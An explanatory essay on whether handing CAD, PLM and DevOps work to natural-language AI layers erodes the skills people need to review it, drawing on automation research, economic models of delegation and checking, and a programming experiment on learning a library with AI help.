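# Does delegating complex software tools to AI erode the expertise needed to oversee it?

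## What a natural-language layer does and what its overseer must know

A natural-language layer is an AI that turns a plain-language request into commands in another program and carries them out. Makers of engineering software now build such layers into their products. A designer who once had to learn where each command was and what it required can now type a sentence and get a part. Someone is still responsible for that part, and the concern is that people who no longer operate a complex tool themselves may lose, or never gain, the skill to catch the AI's mistakes in it. Whether they do depends largely on what they need to know to catch a mistake, and on whether they learn it by operating the tool or in some other way.

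### CAD, PLM and DevOps

Computer-aided design (CAD) is software for building precise, editable models of parts and assemblies. In parametric CAD, the kind discussed here, the designer draws a flat sketch, gives it dimensions and pulls it into a solid, then adds features such as holes and rounded edges (fillets). *ReliCAD* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) defines a parametric model as the combination of its final geometry, its parameters, the constraints that relate its elements to one another, and a replayable history of construction steps. When someone changes a dimension, the program rebuilds the part, and each later feature moves, stays or fails depending on what it refers to. Engineers call the planned version of this behaviour design intent, which *Design Intent*, a help page for the CAD program SOLIDWORKS, defines as "how your model behaves when dimensions are modified".

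Product lifecycle management (PLM) software records a product's parts, versions, approvals and changes. It is built around the bill of materials, a structured list of everything that goes into the product. If a company replaces one bolt with a stronger one, a PLM user finds every assembly that contains the old bolt, opens a change request, collects approvals, and sets the date or serial number from which the new bolt applies (its effectivity). A mistake here may not show up on any drawing, because each part is fine and only the combination the factory builds is wrong.

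DevOps is the practice of building, deploying and running software, largely through scripts and configuration files. An engineer writes a file that describes the servers, databases and network rules a service needs. A tool compares the file with what is running and creates, changes or deletes resources until the two match. A few lines can set up a hundred machines or delete a database that customers depend on. Errors in a live service take effect at once, and some cannot be reversed, whereas a CAD error usually has no effect until somebody makes the part.

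### From request to report

The AI Advisor in the CAD program Onshape only answers questions, using the program's documentation, so it is not a natural-language layer. Onshape lists agents, which are AI systems that take a series of actions with tools, as a future plan. *Where is Digital Engineering Going in 2027?* (burhop, 2026), an essay on engineering software, distinguishes three parts: a model interprets the request, a tool performs a defined operation such as creating a CAD feature, and an agent framework runs the loop around them, choosing tools, examining results and handling failures.

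Autodesk's CAD program Fusion has had such a layer since March 2026. Krenisky (2026) writes in *Autodesk Assistant Enters a New Era* that the assistant maps a request to Fusion operations "behind the scenes" while preserving the parametric history. A second route lets outside AI tools act inside Fusion (Krenisky, 2026, *Introducing the Fusion MCP*), and Autodesk also pitches it to people who have never used CAD. PLM has early examples too. Autodesk offers its assistant for everyday data-management tasks in Vault, its product-data software, and burhop describes a Siemens agent that works out what a parts-list change would affect and executes approved operations after a person confirms them.

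"Behind the scenes" covers several steps. ReliCAD, a research system built on GPT-5.5 that can control Fusion, is a better guide to these steps because its internals are published.

In a program with menus, the command for adding a hole typically opens a dialog box with a field for each detail it needs, such as diameter, depth and position. A request in plain language can leave these details out, and the AI then has to supply them. *LLM4CAD-Editor* (2026) distinguishes requests at three levels: a function ("make room for a second bolt"), an operation ("add a hole") and a parameter ("make the hole 6 mm"). The higher the level, the more the AI has to supply. Dialog boxes also block some bad inputs. In *How Natural Language Input Might Change DfAM and CNC*, Wong (2026) expects many of these safeguards to disappear when prompts replace dialog boxes. Bart Van der Schueren, chief technology officer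 of the 3D-printing company Materialise, told Wong that if a user asks for a thinner wall, the software will most likely make it, and the user has to know the thinnest wall the machine can build.

The layer then interprets the request. ReliCAD does this by rewriting it as a specification, a list of features with their dimensions and constraints. It checks for missing dimensions, unclear references and contradictions, then fills in or revises what is uncertain. Unless the interface displays the specification, the user cannot tell which values the AI supplied.

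The plan sets the order of the features and what each one refers to. A person modelling by hand makes these choices one at a time, often without noticing. A natural-language layer makes them all before anything appears on the screen, unless the user asks to see them first. In a guide to the Fusion assistant, Autodesk (2026) recommends asking for the proposed steps, confirming them, then executing them, and using Undo if the result is wrong. For a fillet, the guide tells users to check that the assistant has found the right edges, that the units are correct, and that it is creating or editing features as they intended. These checks are sensible for a fillet, but they do not cover what a feature's position depends on.

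The layer then issues commands to the CAD kernel, the component that computes the geometry. In ReliCAD, the AI specifies only constraints that carry meaning, such as "parallel" or "concentric". The execution software adds the constraints that join lines into a closed outline and skips redundant ones. The finished model therefore contains constraints that neither the user nor the AI wrote. Someone drawing the sketch by hand would have a chance to see them appear.

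Before handing over its result, ReliCAD checks whether the commands ran and produced a valid model, whether each item of the specification matches the record of the run, and whether rendered views look right. If a check fails, it repairs the model and tries again, up to three times in the published experiments. A user who receives only the final model doesn't see the failed attempts, which might have shown where the model is fragile. The AI also wrote the specification, so a model based on a misread request can pass the item-by-item check. The check on rendered views uses the user's requirements, but a picture cannot show what a dimension depends on.

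Last, the user gets a report, perhaps a single sentence: "Added a 6 mm hole 10 mm from the right edge."

Little of this is hidden, because Fusion records the operations in its timeline, where anyone can open them. But users no longer work through the operations to make the part, so they have to choose to look at them.

### A hole 10 mm from the edge

A designer asks an AI to add a 6 mm hole to a flat bracket 100 mm wide, centred 10 mm from the right edge. Positions are measured from the left edge, so the AI subtracts 10 from 100 and places the hole at 90. It should have set the position to "width minus 10", which would keep the hole 10 mm from the right edge if the width changed. At a width of 100 mm, both versions produce the same bracket, and the one-sentence report is true of either.

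If someone changes the width to 120 mm, the related hole moves to 110 mm and stays 10 mm from the edge, while the fixed hole stays at 90 mm, which is now 30 mm from the edge. If the width shrinks to 95 mm, the fixed hole's centre is 5 mm from the edge, leaving 2 mm of metal beside the hole instead of the 7 mm the designer wanted. At 92 mm, the hole breaks through the side.

The designer who asked for the hole sees it in the right place and measures the correct 10 mm, so neither check reveals the problem. The earliest clue is in the hole's sketch, which has a dimension of 90 mm from the left edge instead of 10 mm from the right. Only a reviewer who expects dimensions to reflect the design's intent would see that this matters. A reviewer with less expertise could still find the problem by typing 120 into the width field and seeing that the hole does not move with the right edge, but would need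 to be in the habit of trying such changes. If nobody makes either check, the next person who could notice is a colleague who widens the bracket months later for another product, probably while thinking about something else. After that, it is the assembler whose bolt does not meet its hole. An automatic rule on minimum edge distance would catch the narrow bracket but pass the wide one, since 30 mm is more than enough.

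Fixing the hole 90 mm from the left may be the better choice if it has to meet a bolt on a machine frame that never moves. CATI's *Design Intent, Not Just for Modeling*, a post by a SOLIDWORKS reseller, shows three sketches that look the same at 100 mm long, with holes at 20 and 80 mm. When the sketches are stretched to 200 mm, one keeps a hole 20 mm from each end and the other two leave the right-hand side bare. To tell which is correct, one has to know what the holes are for; inspecting the shape is not enough.

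AI-written models do contain this kind of fault. In *CRAFT*, Rafi, Jignasu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 write 468 mechanical parts in OpenSCAD, a program that defines shapes in code. With a single request per part, 47.7% of the secondary values referred to other parameters and the rest were plain numbers, some of which will have been harmless. Adding a round of visual correction raised the share that referred to other parameters to 69.1%. When the researchers changed the exposed parameters by 10% or 50%, 97.7% of the single-request results still rendered as valid shapes, so the software would seldom have reported an error. *CADEngBench* (Singh, Dubey and Amador Herrera, 2026) describes an AI-written part whose cone base and circle of bolt holes were wrongly tied to the radius of the flange. Every version tested rebuilt and went through stress analysis without error, but at the smallest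 radius the stress was 3.43 megapascals, against 1.15 in the reference design.

### Command, strategic and engineering knowledge

The bracket example lets us distinguish three kinds of knowledge that usually occur together. Command knowledge is knowing which commands a tool has and how to issue them, such as where the hole command is and what its fields mean. Strategic knowledge is knowing how to structure work in a tool so that it is correct and can be changed later, such as whether to enter "90" or "width minus 10". Engineering knowledge is about the bracket itself, including why 10 mm was chosen, what load the bolt carries, and how much metal must remain. A good mechanical engineer who has never opened a CAD program has engineering knowledge but not the other two kinds.

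Strategic knowledge is the hardest kind to classify, because users learn it from neither the task nor the tool. Bhavnani and John (2000), in *The Strategic Use of Complex Computer Systems*, place it in a layer between the two. Their example is drawing three identical windows. A user can draw all the arcs, then all the vertical lines, then all the horizontal ones, or can draw one window, make sure it has no errors, group it and copy it. A user can know the commands "draw line" and "group" without knowing to check the first window before copying it.

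Long use does not reliably teach such things either. Bhavnani and John recorded an architectural CAD user with more than two years' experience removing ceiling-panel lines that overlapped 21 air vents. He cut and trimmed the lines one by one for about half an hour, although the program could have handled them in groups. He also extended one line to the wrong place and never noticed, which left the drawing inaccurate. Architecture students learned to work with groups after a few weeks of teaching and practice. The research is old and mainly about efficient drafting, so it applies only partly to checking AI work. But if many people issue commands for years without gaining strategic knowledge, they may lose less than it seems by handing the commands to an AI. However, Bhavnani and John name trial and error, along with instruction, as a way people do acquire strategies, and a person who delegates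 the work has fewer chances to try things and see what works.

Vendors say the layer removes only the need to know commands. Krenisky says it lets users concentrate on design intent rather than interface mechanics. But the workflow that Autodesk's own guide recommends most is having the assistant create a design's parameters, which the guide's writer admits to often forgetting to add. For example, it suggests asking for every parameter a phone case would need. Choosing what should be adjustable in a design is strategic work, and here the AI makes the first proposal.

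### The tasks of oversight

Oversight means specifying, reviewing, correcting and, if needed, stopping or undoing what the AI does. These tasks draw on different mixes of knowledge.

| Task | In the bracket example | Knowledge it mainly needs |
|---|---|---|
| Specify | Say that the hole must stay 10 mm from the right edge at any width | Engineering, to know that the edge matters; strategic, to know that the relation needs stating |
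| Review | Open the hole's sketch and try another width before approving | Strategic, to know what to try; a little command knowledge, to do it |
| Detect | Recognise that 30 mm from the edge is wrong | Engineering |
| Diagnose | Trace the fault to the fixed 90 | Strategic and command |
| Recover | Restore the relation, repair features that depend on the hole, find copies already released | All three, plus PLM for the released copies |

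Researchers often measure only one row of this table, using the detection rate, which is the share of errors present that a reviewer catches. A reviewer can have a high detection rate and still be unable to repair the errors they find. Command knowledge matters little for specifying a task but a good deal for diagnosis and recovery. An overseer without it can ask the AI to make the repair, but must then check that repair too.

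The same division holds outside CAD. A configuration file with a hard-coded server address works until that address changes, which is the same kind of error as the one in the bracket. In PLM, the stronger bolt can have the right part number but the wrong effectivity date. The fields differ most in how users recover from errors. A designer can undo a hole, a PLM user may have to recall a released change from suppliers, and a DevOps engineer who has lost a database needs a working backup.

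### Losing a skill, never gaining it, not using it

An overseer can fail to catch the fixed 90 for different reasons. Deskilling is losing a skill through lack of practice. Never-skilling is failing to acquire a skill because the AI did the work people learn it from. Disengagement is having the skill to check but not using it, because one trusts the AI or finds checking tedious.

An unaided test, which measures what a person can do with the AI switched off, helps to tell these apart. Suppose the faulty bracket is given to three designers who each approved one like it that morning. The disengaged designer finds the fault within a minute. The other two miss it, though the deskilled designer would have caught it five years ago and the never-skilled designer would not. Renewed practice should help the deskilled designer, while the never-skilled one needs teaching. Neither helps the disengaged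 designer, who needs either time or a reason to check.

Medical educators have developed these terms in some detail. In *AI as Teammate*, Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues (2026) point out that deskilling shows up as a decline on tests people used to pass, whereas never-skilling produces no visible decline. They note that there is no direct evidence yet of never-skilling in clinical trainees. They also describe mis-skilling, in which a learner absorbs the AI's errors as knowledge. The CAD equivalent would be a novice who learns from AI-made models that holes are simply positioned by coordinates. They observe that, to a supervisor, a learner passively reading AI output looks the same as one evaluating it. A missing skill is not always a loss, however. Surgeons trained after keyhole surgery became common never learned to operate without it and do not need to.

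### Four steps

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in 1983 that automation leaves operators least prepared when they are most needed. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) applies this idea to AI agents and adds that users may never build the domain knowledge they would need to step in. For software tools, the worry depends on four steps, all of which must hold.

1. Delegation reduces practice. For commands this is close to certain. Whether people also get less practice at strategic choices depends on what they hand over. A designer who delegates two dozen identical fillets gives up clicking, and one who delegates the whole part gives up deciding what refers to what. Reviewing AI work might even provide practice of its own.

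2. Less practice means less skill. How much less, and how soon, may vary with the skill and with how well the person learned it to begin with. For a beginner the comparison is with the skill they would otherwise have built.

3. Catching errors takes the skill that has faded. If command knowledge fades and strategic knowledge stays, the overseer can still find the fixed 90, provided they remember how to open a sketch and change a width.

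4. Nothing else catches the errors. Automated checks, a second reviewer, PLM approvals and physical inspection all might. A confirmation button adds little here, because it relies on the same person's skill. Adam's *Autodesk Fusion MCP, explained* (2026), from a company that sells a competing product, notes that nothing in Autodesk's connection for outside AI tools checks a design against physical limits or a team's own standards.

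Disengagement leads to the same bad outcome without the first two steps. A fully skilled reviewer who approves the bracket without opening it lets the error through, as would a reviewer who could not have found it. Missed errors in AI-assisted work are therefore not evidence on their own that anyone's expertise has eroded.

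## Why delegation might weaken oversight, and why it might not

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that automation undermines the people who supervise it. She wrote about process plants, with some examples from aircraft. In five pages, she reasons from other people's studies and reports no experiment of her own. Her argument has several premises, and some apply to engineering software better than others, though later writers often reduce it to the claim that automation makes people lose their skills.

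### What automation leaves to the operator

Designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, which Bainbridge calls "an arbitrary collection of tasks". The operator usually has to monitor the automatic system and, when it doesn't work, either take over or call someone more experienced.

Taking over a process requires skills that monitoring it does not exercise. When experienced operators move a process to a new level, they make few adjustments and the output changes smoothly. Novices overshoot and correct, so the output swings around the target. These physical skills fade without use, especially the fine timing. An expert who has monitored for a long time may therefore perform like a novice, and will struggle to tell whether an odd reading comes from the process or from a clumsy correction. Yet people take over mainly when something has gone wrong, which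 calls for more skill than usual.

Diagnosing a fault requires knowledge of the process. People recall knowledge easily only if they use it often, and Bainbridge adds that they develop knowledge of a process only by using it and seeing the results. They retain little from classroom teaching without practice. She reports a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. Her account therefore covers both deskilling, where operators who now only monitor lose their skills, and never-skilling, where their successors never develop those skills because they never ran the plant by hand.

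Operators also keep a running mental picture of what the plant is doing. Manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build it up. Someone who suddenly has to take over an automated plant must act without that picture.

Vigilance experiments found that even highly motivated people cannot effectively monitor a display for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. An alarm can replace this monitoring, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Asking operators to keep a log is of limited help, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Even an attentive operator would have trouble checking an automatic controller's decisions. The company installed the controller because it makes better decisions than a person does. The operator cannot repeat its calculations in real time and can only judge whether the results seem acceptable,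 using the same judgement the company had found inadequate.

Two of Bainbridge's smaller points apply closely to natural-language layers. The first is that automatic control can hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the fault is too large to control. ReliCAD's unseen repair attempts could similarly hide a fragile model. She also asks how much operators learn about a process when the display is so clear that they don't have to think. A one-sentence report that a hole is finished is very clear, so it raises the same question.

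Bainbridge's last irony is that the most reliable systems may need the greatest investment in training, because they need human help so rarely that their operators get almost no practice.

Not all of this applies to a designer using CAD. Entering a hole's diameter requires no fine timing, and a designer can take an afternoon to review a bracket. Bainbridge concludes that people without time pressure can be impressive problem solvers. A DevOps engineer woken at night by a failing service is much closer to her operator, because the engineer must act quickly and needs to know the system's state. Her point that unused knowledge fades could apply to both the designer and the engineer, since it does not depend on speed, but she offers the least direct evidence for it. She appeals to how memory works in general and asks readers to think of a school subject they have not used since the exam. She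 gives no measurements of operators whose knowledge had faded.

### Checking can be easier than doing

Bainbridge's argument matters most if judging the machine's work takes the same skill as doing it, and for many tasks it doesn't. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, points out that a sudoku takes a long time to solve, but a finished one is trivial to check. Building a site like Instagram takes a team of engineers years, but an ordinary user can soon tell whether it works. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, gives an extreme case. Recovering two 1000-digit primes from their product is practically impossible, but confirming a proposed answer takes a split second. When checking is that easy, an unreliable AI is tolerable because its user can discard the wrong answers and ask again.

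The advantage of checking over solving may even grow as tasks get harder. *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (2025) found that on most of the difficult web search tasks it tested, AI systems needed fewer tool calls to check a candidate answer than to find one, and the gap widened with difficulty. The checkers were also AI systems, so the result is about the tasks rather than human reviewers.

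Plenty of engineering work is easier to check than to do. Someone who can't model a gearbox can still see on the screen that two of its parts overlap. A team can also write a test once and run it on every later change, so its checking improves even if its members' skills don't. Cunningham (2025), in *LLM verification*, notes that mathematicians already run AI-written proofs through proof-checking software, and programmers run AI-written code through automated tests. He expects the practice to spread to other knowledge work. AI can also help with the remaining human review. *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, a talk on overseeing language models, points out that deciding whether a reported bug is real is much easier than finding it. If all this holds, overseers can stay in control by choosing good checks, even if they can no longer do the work by hand.

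But in most of these examples, the criterion is available before the answer is, as with the rules of sudoku. The test that reveals the fault in the previous section's bracket takes seconds, but the reviewer has to think of it. Checking can therefore take little effort and still require knowledge.

When there is no ready test, checking work may take more effort than doing it. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026), a paper on research carried out through AI agents, argues that reviewing someone else's 200-line script takes more focused effort than writing it, because the reviewer must reconstruct the logic before judging it. The reviewer may also have to work through constructions they don't understand, which they could have avoided if they had written the script themselves. The paper predicts that tired reviewers will disengage, skimming the code and so letting plausible errors through.

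More capable AI does not automatically remove the difficulty of oversight. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (2026) argues that a model can become better at producing work without becoming equally good at checking it. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) adds that people would still have to specify what they want even if automatic checking were perfect. For example, someone has to decide that the distance from the hole to the edge matters before a test can check it.

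The checking argument is therefore strongest where a team can turn its intentions into tests. Writing those tests takes engineering and strategic knowledge, but little command knowledge.

### Compilers and calculators

Programmers went through a similar change with compilers, which are programs that translate code in a language such as C into the instructions a processor carries out. Early programmers wrote those instructions, or something close to them, by hand. Many programmers today have never written any, and they have not lost control of their software as a result. They test and correct it in the language they know, while a few specialists maintain the compilers. The change also left programmers more time for the overall structure of their programs. If knowing CAD commands is like knowing processor instructions, most engineers can do without it.

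Research on calculators is also encouraging. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, cite two meta-analyses, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, in which using calculators improved students' operational and problem-solving skills. They treat this as serious evidence against assuming that every tool weakens its users. They think generative AI might differ because earlier tools took over storage and calculation but left people to compose their own thoughts, though they call this a hypothesis with limited support.

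Compilers are more predictable than a natural-language layer. The economists Autor and Thompson (2026) observe in *Beyond Job Displacement* that older machines followed procedures people had written, whereas modern AI learns from examples and usually cannot state the rules it has learned. A programming language's definition fixes what most statements mean, so programmers can predict what the compiler will preserve. A request for a hole 10 mm from the edge of a 100 mm wide part does not settle whether the model should store the hole's position as "90" or "width minus 10". If a program is missing something it needs, a compiler normally stops with an error message, while a natural-language layer may fill the gap and continue.

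Programmers keep and edit their source code, and rarely look at what the compiler produced. CAD users keep the parametric model, and colleagues edit that model rather than the prompt that produced it, so the model corresponds to source code. The CAD kernel resembles a compiler because it computes geometry from the model by fixed procedures that few designers need to understand. A compiler is a poor comparison for an AI that writes the model, because someone will still have to read and change what the AI wrote.

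### When automation raises the expertise a job demands

Delegating part of a job can also make the rest more demanding. *Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) treats an occupation as a bundle of tasks, and a worker must be able to do every task that a machine doesn't. If automation removes the easier tasks, the remaining tasks require more expertise on average, so fewer people qualify and wages rise. If it removes the harder tasks, more people qualify and wages fall.

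Their main example compares two kinds of clerk whose routine work computers took over between 1980 and 2018. Accounting clerks stopped doing basic bookkeeping but kept the problem-solving, and their wages rose by 39% while their employment fell by 32%. Inventory clerks stopped doing the tracking and pricing calculations but kept the counting and stocking. Their wages fell by 13% and their employment grew by 175%. Autor and Thompson found the same pattern across 303 US occupations, measuring expertise by how rare and specialised the words in task descriptions were. When the expertise an occupation required rose by one standard deviation, its wages rose by about 18%.

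For CAD, this suggests that the effect depends on what the AI takes over. If the AI issues the commands but the designer still chooses the dimensions and dependencies, the job becomes more like the accounting clerk's. If the AI makes those choices too, and the designer only describes a part and approves it, people with less expertise can do the job. The same tool can have both effects in one office. In their essay, Autor and Thompson expect AI coding tools to relieve senior engineers of routine work, but also to take over the basic programming that was the most expert work junior engineers did.

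This is a good reason to doubt that automation always makes work less skilled, but it leaves two gaps about oversight. First, a job can demand more expertise without the people doing it having more. Autor and Thompson recognise that AI may remove the tasks on which juniors learn, and they expect apprenticeships, simulators and similar arrangements to replace those tasks. That is a forecast, and their data stop in 2018. Second, their formal model assumes that once a machine can do a task, nobody needs expertise in it. This is reasonable for adding up a ledger, since nobody rechecks the software's sums, but it excludes tasks where a person must still review the machine's work.

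### A worker who chooses whether to check

Even a person who can check may decide that it isn't worth the effort. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model a rational worker who makes two choices for each task. One is the probability *d* of giving it to the AI. The other is the effort *s*, between 0 and 1, to spend checking the result. If the check reveals an error, the worker redoes the task by hand. The chance that the task ends in success is

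(1 − *d*) × *p*w + *d* × *p*a + *d* × (1 − *p*a) × φ(*s*) × *p*w

Here *p*w and *p*a are the success rates of the worker and the AI, and φ(*s*) is the detection rate at effort *s*. The sum adds work done correctly by hand, AI work that was right from the start, and AI errors that the worker caught and successfully redid. More effort raises the detection rate, with diminishing returns. How fast it rises depends on the worker's skill at checking, termed "verification reliability" in the model.

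The worker weighs the chance of success against the effort of doing, checking and redoing the task. Both change linearly with *d*, so partial delegation never beats the better of the two extremes. The worker therefore does everything by hand, delegates everything and checks it, or delegates everything and checks nothing. A tiny difference in ability can change which of these a worker chooses.

In the paper's model, a worker who is slightly better at checking the AI's output can produce worse work. With the default values, the worker succeeds 75% of the time and the AI 65%. Suppose that doing the task by hand takes 1.35 units of effort, and that two workers differ only in verification reliability, with scores of 0.20 and 0.21. By the model's equations, the worker at 0.20 does everything by hand and succeeds 75% of the time. The worker at 0.21 delegates everything, catches about 14% of the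 AI's errors and succeeds 69% of the time. This worker delegates because checking is now just good enough that the 0.90 units of effort saved outweigh the extra failures, as the worker values them. The employer cares almost twice as much about success and is clearly worse off. A much better checker, with a score of 2, also delegates everything, but catches 72% of the errors and succeeds 84% of the time.

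More capable AI can lead weak checkers to produce worse results, because more of them delegate without checking. The jumps partly reflect the simplicity of Huang and colleagues' model. When they add a penalty that rises with heavier delegation, some workers delegate only part of their work and the change becomes gradual, but weak checkers can still produce worse results than before.

Huang and colleagues also show how to fit the model to data, using one radiology clinician's readings of 38 chest X-rays. The clinician alone matched the experts on all 14 conditions in 44.7% of cases, and the AI alone did so in 36.8%. With the AI, the clinician matched them in 39.5% of cases and took about a third less time than alone. In the model's terms, this clinician caught about 9% of the AI's errors. The calculation leaves out cases where the clinician overruled an AI answer that matched the experts.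 Huang and colleagues present it as an illustration, not a test of the model.

The model treats skill at checking as fixed and leaves out learning and deskilling. It therefore explains how oversight can fail without any erosion of expertise, and cannot show whether delegation causes such erosion. A companion paper by two of the same researchers, Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, lets skill change over time. Skill grows with practice and decays when the person delegates. If someone always delegates the same share *p* of their tasks, skill settles at

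(1 − *p*) / (1 − *p* + Δ*p*)

where 1 is perfect skill and Δ is the strength of decay. At the paper's default of Δ = 2, a person who always delegates 30% of tasks ends up at 0.54.

The outcome is more extreme when people adjust their reliance to results, delegating more whenever the AI outperforms them. They then drift towards either full skill with no delegation or no skill with complete delegation, and a small difference in starting skill or reliance can determine which. With better AI, more starting points lead to the low-skill outcome. If people also learn by studying the AI's output, the low-skill outcome remains, but they keep some skill in it. These results assume that unused skill decays, so they are not evidence that CAD skill does. They also concern skill at doing the task, and the companion model does not include checking.

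Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, do connect doing work with being able to check it. In their model, the cost of checking equals the expert's wage, multiplied by the time an error takes to become apparent, divided by the expert's experience. They assume that people build this experience through routine work, so automating junior tasks reduces the future supply of people who can check, which they call the "Missing Junior Loop". The result depends on that assumption, and they suggest simulated practice as another source of experience. Their formula also implies that exposing errors sooner would make checking cheaper. For the bracket, a routine test that tries other widths would do this for experts and beginners alike.

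### The arithmetic of missed errors

Worse checking does not necessarily mean more bad parts or failed services, because the AI may also make fewer errors. The number that matters is

errors that get through = volume × AI error rate × (1 − detection rate)

The figures below are illustrative and do not come from any study.

| Changes made | AI error rate | Detection rate | Errors that get through |
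|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 80% | 2 |
| 100 | 2% | 40% | 1.2 |
| 200 | 2% | 40% | 2.4 |
| 100 | 4% | 50% | 2 |

In the first row, the AI makes ten errors and a good reviewer catches eight, so two get through. In the second, the reviewer catches only half as large a share, but fewer errors get through because the AI has improved so much. If easier delegation then doubles the number of changes, more errors get through than in the first row. In the last row, the AI errs 4% of the time, and the reviewer must still catch half of its errors to match the first row's total of two. With a 2% error rate and 100 changes, two errors would get through even if the reviewer caught none.

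Those who expect better AI to solve the problem are relying on the error rate to fall faster than the volume of changes grows and the detection rate drops. Volume could easily grow too fast for that. Monperrus, writing about the flood of AI-generated scientific papers, gives the rule "never pair an infinite producer with a finite checker". Higher volume may also lower the detection rate, because a reviewer with twice as many changes has half as long for each. Rarer errors may lower it too, if reviewers stop expecting to find any, as Bainbridge's point about vigilance suggests.

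The sum treats every error as equally harmful. A hole in the wrong place on a prototype wastes an hour, while a deleted customer database may put a company out of business. If the errors that remain after the AI improves are on average twice as harmful as the earlier ones, the 1.2 errors in the second row do more damage than the two in the first.

It also ignores how hard each error is to notice. Suppose that eight of the ten errors in the first row are easy to see, such as missing holes, and the other two are hidden dependencies like the fixed 90, which only an expert would notice. A non-expert reviewer catches the eight visible errors and misses the two hidden ones. A better AI then stops making the visible errors but still makes the hidden ones. The error rate falls from 10% to 2%, but two errors still get through, and the reviewer's detection rate falls from 80% to zero even though their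 skill hasn't changed. To tell whether the reviewer's skill had changed, one would have to test them on equally difficult errors before and after.

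## Experiments on people learning a skill with AI help

The theories above mostly assume that people build skill by doing the work themselves. Experiments can test this on a small scale. Researchers take people who lack a skill, let some of them learn it with AI, and then give everyone an unaided test. A lower score in the AI group is evidence of never-skilling. The experiments below cover programming, mathematics, logic puzzles and unfamiliar topics in science and technology. None used CAD, PLM or infrastructure software, and the programming experiments are the closest to it.

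### Learning a Python library with a chat assistant

Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran the experiment that most resembles learning a professional tool for their paper *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*. They asked 52 programmers to work with Trio, which none of them had used before. Trio is a library (a package of ready-made code) that lets a program written in the language Python do several things at once. It has its own commands and its own way of structuring a program, so learning it takes both command and strategic knowledge.

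Participants had up to 35 minutes to write both a timer that printed each passing second while other functions ran and a function that fetched records and handled missing ones. Everyone had instructions, examples and web search. A randomly chosen half also had a chat assistant, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which could see their code and write a complete, correct solution on request. Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, says the researchers told participants that a quiz would follow but encouraged them to work as quickly as possible. Participants received a flat fee of $150, regardless of their quiz scores.

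Participants took the 14-question quiz minutes later, without AI. They had to find and explain faults in code, say what a piece of code does, and explain the ideas behind the library. Shen and Tamkin chose these question types because people need these skills to supervise AI-written code. They left out questions on writing code because small syntax errors are easy to fix with an AI or a web search.

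The AI group averaged 50% and the group without AI averaged 67%. The gap of 17 percentage points is a fall of about a quarter, so calling it a "17% reduction" understates it. (The paper also gives the difference as 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points.) The gap is 0.738 standard deviations (Cohen's *d*). If scores follow a bell curve, about 77% of people without AI would score above the AI group's average. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about once in a hundred such experiments (p = 0.01). But with 26 people in each group, the size of the effect is uncertain, and the standard formula gives a 95% confidence interval for *d* from about 0.2 to 1.3.

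The AI group gained little in return. It finished about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.39), although all of its members completed the second task and four people without AI did not. Some participants spent up to 11 minutes composing questions to the assistant. In a pilot with 20 people, the AI group was significantly faster, and its quiz scores were even further behind (*d* = 1.7). People without AI lost time on general Python syntax in that pilot, so Shen and Tamkin added syntax hints to the main study. Two earlier pilots on a different recruitment platform failed because about a quarter to a third of the people told not to use AI used it anyway.

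The gap between the groups was largest on debugging questions and smallest on questions about reading code. Shen and Tamkin suspect that people learned to debug by getting stuck. The typical participant without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one for the typical participant with AI. Many errors were typing slips, but some could only be fixed by someone who understood Trio. For example, a programmer who leaves out the word "await" gets a warning, and has to work out how Trio runs functions to resolve it. Shen and Tamkin did not preregister the comparison by question type, and they did not test whether running into errors caused the learning.

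CAD users might also learn from failures, such as the ones that ReliCAD repairs out of sight, but no experiment here tests this.

Of the 52 participants, 29 had been coding for seven years or more, although Anthropic describes the sample as mostly junior. The participants were new to Trio but not to programming, and the group without AI scored higher at every level of experience. Never-skilling may therefore affect experienced people as well as apprentices. An engineer with ten years' experience in one CAD program who starts using another through an AI is in much the same position.

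The software blog Engineer's Codex objects that the quiz left out code writing, where AI helps most, and tested what the group without AI had practised. That omission is a reason to trust the quiz on oversight, because reviewers need to read and debug code more than they need to write it. The blog also argues that the experiment measured how much people absorbed from a 35-minute tutorial, not skill formation in any meaningful sense. This objection is harder to answer, and Shen and Tamkin accept that skills form over months or years and that their participants had less reason to learn Trio than if their jobs had required it.

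### Six ways of using the assistant

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 of the 26 people in the AI group into six patterns of use.

| Pattern | What people did | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generation then comprehension | Had the AI write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Hybrid code and explanation | Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
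| Conceptual inquiry | Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| AI delegation | Had the AI write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Progressive reliance | Began with questions, then handed over all the writing | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Iterative AI debugging | Repeatedly had the AI check or fix their code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

The 12 people in the three upper rows averaged about 69%, roughly the same as the group without AI, while the 12 in the lower rows averaged about 33%. These averages don't establish that AI does no harm to people who ask it for explanations, or that a designer could stay competent by asking the assistant why it measured a hole from the left edge.

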